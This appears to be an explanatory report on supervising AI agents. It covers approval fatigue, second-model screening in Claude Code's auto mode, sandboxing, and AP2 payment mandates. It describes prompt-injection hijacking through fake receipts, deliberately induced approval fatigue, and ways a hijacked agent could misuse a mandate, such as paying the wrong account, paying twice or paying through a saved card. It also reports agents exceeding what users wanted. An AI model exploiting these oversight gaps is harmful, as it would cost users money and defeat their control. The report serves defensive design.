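Supervising an agent can also help people avoid manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used manipulative web pages themselves with people who supervised an agent on them. Of 16 kinds of manipulation, such as misleading default settings, the supervisors avoided ten more often, four equally often and two less often. They almost always examined explicit requests, such as one before placing an order. But they tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and some never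 saw the other products on offer.

### How many harmful requests get through

Assume that 1 request in 200 is harmful and that the user catches 60% of the harmful ones, however many requests there are. The chance that any given request is harmful and gets approved is then 1/200 × 0.4, or 0.2%. The assumed 60% is close to the rate Yan's participants achieved when they answered every prompt, and far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

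| | 10 requests a day | 100 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests per day | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Caught per day | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Passed per day | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Average time between passes | 50 days | 5 days |
| Passed per year | 7 | 73 |

At Anthropic's rates, a fresh reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests and a tired one catches 5%. A fresh reviewer handling 10 requests a day would then approve about 15 harmful ones a year, and a tired reviewer handling 100 a day would approve about 173. Most of that increase comes from the number of requests, because even the fresh reviewer misses most of the harmful ones.

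The table keeps the harmful share of requests constant, which fits a user who gives the agent ten times as much work. If a developer instead made the agent ask about ten times as many minor steps, the extra requests would all be harmless, so there would still be 0.05 harmful ones a day, now 1 in 2,000. The extra requests would do damage only by tiring the user. If that cut the catch rate from 60% to 20%, the number of harmful requests approved would double, from 0.02 to 0.04 a day.

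*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, a guard that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five. The paper did not test this with human reviewers.

An attacker could deliberately cause approval fatigue, and the Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks. The fake receipt that adds approvals under SPIDES would have a similar effect.

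### Asking less often

An agent can make fewer requests if it runs in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage and so can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. A browser agent has no such space when it works in the user's real accounts.

Users who get too many requests often turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's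 files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking.

People do not necessarily make better decisions when they get fewer requests. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the study did not test the effect of fewer requests over months.

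Well-timed requests can also save work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at calculated points during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them because users caught errors before the agent built on them. The study did not include attacks.

Software could also predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, but only 66.9% of the time for people with no history of choices. A model that copies a tired user's answers will also copy the mistakes. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

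Some evidence supports asking users to approve only irreversible actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. However, a third of Yan's participants approved a deletion that the prompt described as permanent, so people may not check carefully even when an action is irreversible.

### Showing what the action will do

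Many approval prompts give users too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that most production prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, means approving whatever code is in that file.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give people better information. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one harmful request, the agent asks to send an auditor `report.csv`, which it built from the raw invoices, although the user told it to send only summary totals. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a volunteer could spot the problem only from the file's history. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

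| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

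Exact details alone prevented about a fifth of the harmful approvals. The consequence statement seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference from the full log could be chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests were harmful and they had reason to be suspicious.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, the 21 approvals that SPIDES might need for the receipts errand would take nearly 12 minutes, about as long as doing the errand by hand.

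*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a confirmation card for browser agents, but it has not yet been tested on real people to see how often they catch bad actions or how tired they get of checking.

### Letting a second model screen requests

Claude Code's auto mode sends risky kinds of action to a second model for approval instead of to the user. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read, so neither can influence the second model's decision. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

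Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped six more commands than auto mode alone.

The model does worse on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, security researchers at Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

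Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Screening helped in Claude Code because auto mode blocks the action. The model in Yan's study referred every overreaching action to the user, and users let nearly half of them through. Anthropic's figures all come from coding, where a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, whereas a payment to the wrong phone account looks much like a payment to the right one.

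### Making mistakes reversible

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletion to a recycle bin, and that high-impact actions generally require a preview or confirmation. Anthropic applies this idea in Claude Code's auto mode, which can edit files inside a project without asking because version control keeps earlier versions and lets the developer review the changes.

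The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) takes a snapshot, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, and records what happens. If the effects are harmful, it restores the snapshot. Approvers who saw only a command's text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones that looked similar. Judging by observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms. An agent can't test a payment this way on a phone company's website, because trying it takes the money out of the user's account.

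Undoing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether finished tasks were correct. Hossain and colleagues, summing up this line of work, write that a better display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

For the receipts errand, these ideas would reduce the approval requests to two. The phone payment would need a separate request showing the payee, account number and amount. For the other request, the agent could save the six claims as drafts, if the expense site allows it, and show them in one list with each hotel, date, total and source email. A user who had asked for six receipts would have a good chance of noticing a seventh line, but could much more easily miss a wrong date on one of the six.

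## Authorising an agent in advance for when the user is away

If a phone bill falls due while the user is on a long flight, an operator-presence check holds the payment until the user can approve it, and the phone company may add a late fee. The user could instead set limits before leaving and let the agent pay within them. The phone company and the card issuer would then need proof that the user set those limits and that the agent kept to them.

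A mandate supplies that proof. It is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay for, which the merchant and the payment provider check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, specifies one way to write and check mandates. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, and its main addition, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, is support for payments made while the user is away.

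### Two mandates for each purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits a purchase among five roles, although one company can fill several. For the phone bill, they would be:

- the shopping agent, which finds the bill and tries to pay it;
- the merchant, here the phone company;
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which releases a means of payment;
- the merchant's payment processor, which takes the money;
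- the trusted surface, a screen that shows the user the terms and collects consent.

The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The wallet, card network and processor check the payment mandate, which covers the amount, payee and card. Either mandate can be closed, applying to one exact purchase, or open, containing only limits.

#### With the user present

In human-present mode, the user signs the exact purchase:

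1. The phone company sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the bill and the total.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that would change if any detail of the checkout changed.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the details. The user confirms, for example with a face scan, and the surface signs both mandates.
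4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the phone company, which compares the mandate with the checkout it issued. The processor then checks the token and takes the payment.

AP2 accepts that an ordinary online checkout can often replace all this, because the user sees the final purchase either way. AP2's extra benefit is a signed record that can be used in disputes.

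#### With the user away

In human-not-present mode, the user signs limits and the agent signs the purchase:

1. The agent drafts open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key.
2. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who confirms. The surface signs them, and the user leaves.
3. Later, the agent gets a signed checkout from the phone company.
4. The agent's software writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with the agent's private key. Each one includes a hash of the open mandate that permits it.
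5. The wallet and the phone company each receive an open mandate and a closed one, and check the closed one against the limits.

As with a sender-constrained token, a thief who copies the open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

### Who checks what

| Who | Always checks | Also checks if the user was away |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | The mandate matches the latest checkout it issued | The merchant and the items are on the allowed lists |
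| Wallet and, where involved, card network | The payment mandate is genuine | The payee, amount and card are within the limits |
| Payment processor | The payment token belongs to this checkout | The payment is linked to the open checkout mandate |

All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its part in the sale. A checker that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as violated. It can then return an error that sends the purchase back to the user for direct approval.

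The agent shows each checker only the limits that checker needs. For example, a phone company that uses a separate payment processor doesn't need to see the user's spending cap, so the company can't set a price just below the cap.

### Why a language model can't run the consent screen

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. A hijacked model in charge of the consent screen could show "£40 to your phone company" and collect a signature on £400 to someone else, even if the user signed with a passkey. AP2 therefore requires the trusted surface, where the user gives consent, to run on ordinary code rather than a language model.

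In an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent sends the user's wallet two separate objects. One holds the merchant's name and the amount to display, and the other holds the mandates to sign. The amounts agree in the example, but a wallet that didn't compare them could show the user one amount and have them sign for another.

The screen might belong to a wallet app, a browser or the agent's own app. In the last case, the company behind the agent may sign the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate is then the company's statement that the user agreed, so AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing the key.

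A screen that displays the terms accurately can still show bad terms, because the agent drafts them. If a fake receipt has already influenced the agent, the user has to notice that the limits are wrong. The user can avoid this by signing before the agent opens the inbox.

### The phone bill as a mandate

Suppose the user's bill is usually about £35. Before the flight, at 9:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the user agrees to one payment of up to £40 to the phone company within 48 hours. The open payment mandate might contain:

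```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "phone-company", "name": "Example Phone Company" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "GBP",
      "max": 4000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..."
    }
  ],
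  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796288400
}
```

The `vct` field gives the type of mandate. The `max` of 4000 is in pence. The `payment.reference` entry ties this mandate to the open checkout mandate that the user signs with it, and `cnf` holds the agent's key. The two times at the end are 48 hours (172,800 seconds) apart. AP2 permits repeat payments through a separate recurrence constraint, which this mandate omits because the user wants only one payment.

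Programmers can easily confuse the units in AP2's payment limits. AP2 defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of pence or cents, but the example beside that definition shows a maximum of 100.50 dollars. The example for `payment.budget`, which caps the total of repeated payments, is in whole dollars. A programmer who copied a maximum of 4000 pence from `payment.amount_range` into `payment.budget` could allow £4,000 instead of £40.

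An open mandate isn't tied to a particular purchase, so the agent can use it at any time until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, and its sample mandates last an hour. A two-day expiry gives the agent time to retry if the phone company's site is down. A 30-day expiry would give a hijacked agent another four weeks to misuse the mandate. Some tasks need that long, such as buying concert tickets when they go on sale. AP2 therefore advises developers to give users a way to manage their active mandates and to notify them even when the agent works alone.

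### What a hijacked agent could still do

If a fake receipt led the agent to try to pay a stranger's shop, or to pay £400, the wallet would block the payment. The agent could still do harm within the mandate.

The agent could pay the wrong phone account. The payment mandate names the phone company as payee, and a stranger's account at the same company has the same payee. None of AP2's payment constraints covers the customer's account number. The checkout mandate can list the items the agent may buy, so it could prevent this if the phone company gave every bill its own item number. But the user would need that number before leaving, so this works only for a bill that has already arrived.

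The agent could also try to pay twice. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but that rule binds the agent's own software. The wallet, network and processor are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates. One sentence in AP2 assigns the duty not to reuse a mandate to the non-deterministic part of the agent, meaning the model. This is probably a mistake, since the documentation elsewhere suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

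Or the agent could do nothing at all and let the bill go unpaid.

The largest gap is outside the protocol, because a mandate limits only payments that use it. If the agent is logged in to the phone company's website, where the user has saved a card, it can press "Pay" there. The £40 cap protects the user only if the agent has no other way to pay. The mandate also has no effect on the webmail, so the agent could still forward the user's bank notices.

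*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports prompt-injection experiments on a working AP2 prototype. They revealed several kinds of weakness that developers could introduce by accident. The paper appeared in January, before version 0.2.

### Looser limits

The table shows the most a hijacked agent could spend under different versions of the phone mandate, assuming the wallet enforces every limit and refuses a second payment where the mandate covers only one.

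| Mandate | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|
| One payment, up to £40, 48 hours | £40 |
| One payment, up to £400, 48 hours | £400 |
| Repeat payments on demand, up to £40 each, 48 hours | £115,200 at one payment a minute |
| The same, with a total budget of £80 | £80 |
| Monthly payments, up to £40 each, 12 in total, one year | £480 |

A card limit or a bank's fraud checks would probably stop the £115,200 case long before the end, but the mandate would not. The recurrence constraint has an optional maximum number of payments, and the budget is a separate constraint that applies only if the agent includes it when drafting the mandate. The list of constraints is also optional in AP2.

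The payee probably matters more than the amount. A user who has overpaid a phone company by £40 can ask for a refund or leave the money as credit, provided it went to the right account. If the authorisation names no payee, the same £40 could go to a shop that the attacker runs.

People may not want to sign such limits. Yan's participants mostly preferred to be asked, though someone about to board a plane may choose differently.

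### The move to the FIDO Alliance

When Google released version 0.2 of AP2, it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that its Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, would develop specifications for purchases by agents. The alliance's other group, on agent authentication, is working on how users delegate actions to agents and how services distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

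Mastercard contributed a companion framework, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that sets out who may do what, for whom and within which limits. Verifiable Intent provides the evidence by linking the user to a cryptographic key, often through a check on the user's device, and recording the limits the user set. It shows each party only the part it needs. A card issuer could then verify what the user approved without relying on the agent company's logs. Verifiable Intent also works with protocols other than AP2.

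That evidence shows what the user signed. If they signed a £400 cap without reading it, the evidence will show that the payment was within the limits, which could count against them in a dispute.

Neither group seems to have finished a specification yet. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the work as under development and lists no published documents. Shikiar also expects certification to matter, because a standard is of little use unless products follow it consistently. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports from the alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference that the industry still had to work out what evidence to require and when. Ryan Galluzzo, of the US standards agency NIST, warned there that policies must avoid exhausting people with requests for consent.

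Meanwhile, card companies have begun testing advance authorisation. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee in a live purchase, following instructions that the customer had given beforehand and that were recorded with Verifiable Intent. Mastercard and the payment company Antom also completed a pilot in Singapore, in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. The coffee purchase shows that the parts work together, but not how the system would handle a hostile merchant or a confused agent.

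American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework in October. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the customer approves limits, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, which then restrict the digital card number the agent uses. The card issuer learns these limits before the agent buys anything. The framework has no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for agents and asked for comments.

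Because several schemes overlap, the user could end up with a mandate that the phone company doesn't accept. AP2 has an error code for this, and the purchase can then return to an ordinary checkout. If the user is on a flight and can't complete that checkout, the bill goes unpaid.

### Products that keep working when the user leaves

OpenAI's cloud browser in ChatGPT Work already runs while the user is away, but it takes the opposite approach to payments and waits for a confirmation. A user who gave it the receipts errand before a flight might land to find the receipts collected but the phone bill unpaid.

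Meta's Hatch and Google's auto browse are likewise meant to stop and ask before sensitive steps.

While the user is away, these products let the agent read a logged-in inbox but not make payments, even though payments are the easiest step to limit in advance. Blocking payments makes sense as long as most merchants can't check a mandate. For the inbox, the user depends on site permissions and the model's resistance to planted text.

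Merchants can also refuse agents altogether. Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) mentions that Amazon has blocked agents from Meta's Muse. Proof, which sells identity checks for agents, attributes such conflicts to agents being able to do more than they can prove their users authorised. That explanation favours Proof's own product, and a shop may have commercial reasons to keep out another company's agent even if the agent can fully prove its user's authorisation.

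### Tasks that don't fit into a mandate

AP2 lets other developers add new kinds of mandate and constraint, so in principle the same method could cover more than payments. Each new constraint needs a name, a data format and an algorithm for checking whether an action satisfies it. The need for an algorithm excludes much of what people ask agents to do.

| Task | Limits that code can check | What they miss |
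|---|---|---|
| Pay the phone bill | Payee, amount, date | Whether the user has already paid |
| File six hotel claims | Number of claims, highest total, range of dates | Whether each claim matches a genuine receipt |
| Ask a hotel for a missing receipt | Recipient, number of messages | What the message discloses |
| Book a pleasant hotel | City, dates, price | Whether the user would find it pleasant |

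The same limit applies to shopping. One example in AP2's documentation is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but "near the main stage" can be checked only if someone turns it into a list of acceptable tickets. If the agent makes that list, the user must again either trust the agent's judgement or read every line.

American Express draws a similar boundary. It plans to cover eligible cardholders for charges caused by an agent's error, if a registered agent sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. But ABC Money quotes terms under which claims may fail if the customer's intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", with "best" and "really nice" as examples. Customers who want that protection will have to describe purchases in terms a computer can test.

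Outside payments, there is often nobody to check a mandate. Card issuers and merchants already check transactions because they can lose money on bad ones, and AP2 adds to those checks. A webmail provider doesn't ask for comparable proof before sending a message. For an agent to send email under a mandate, the provider would have to require one, check the recipient and number of messages against it, and refuse any message it doesn't cover. The provider would also have to stop the agent from sending through the user's normal session.
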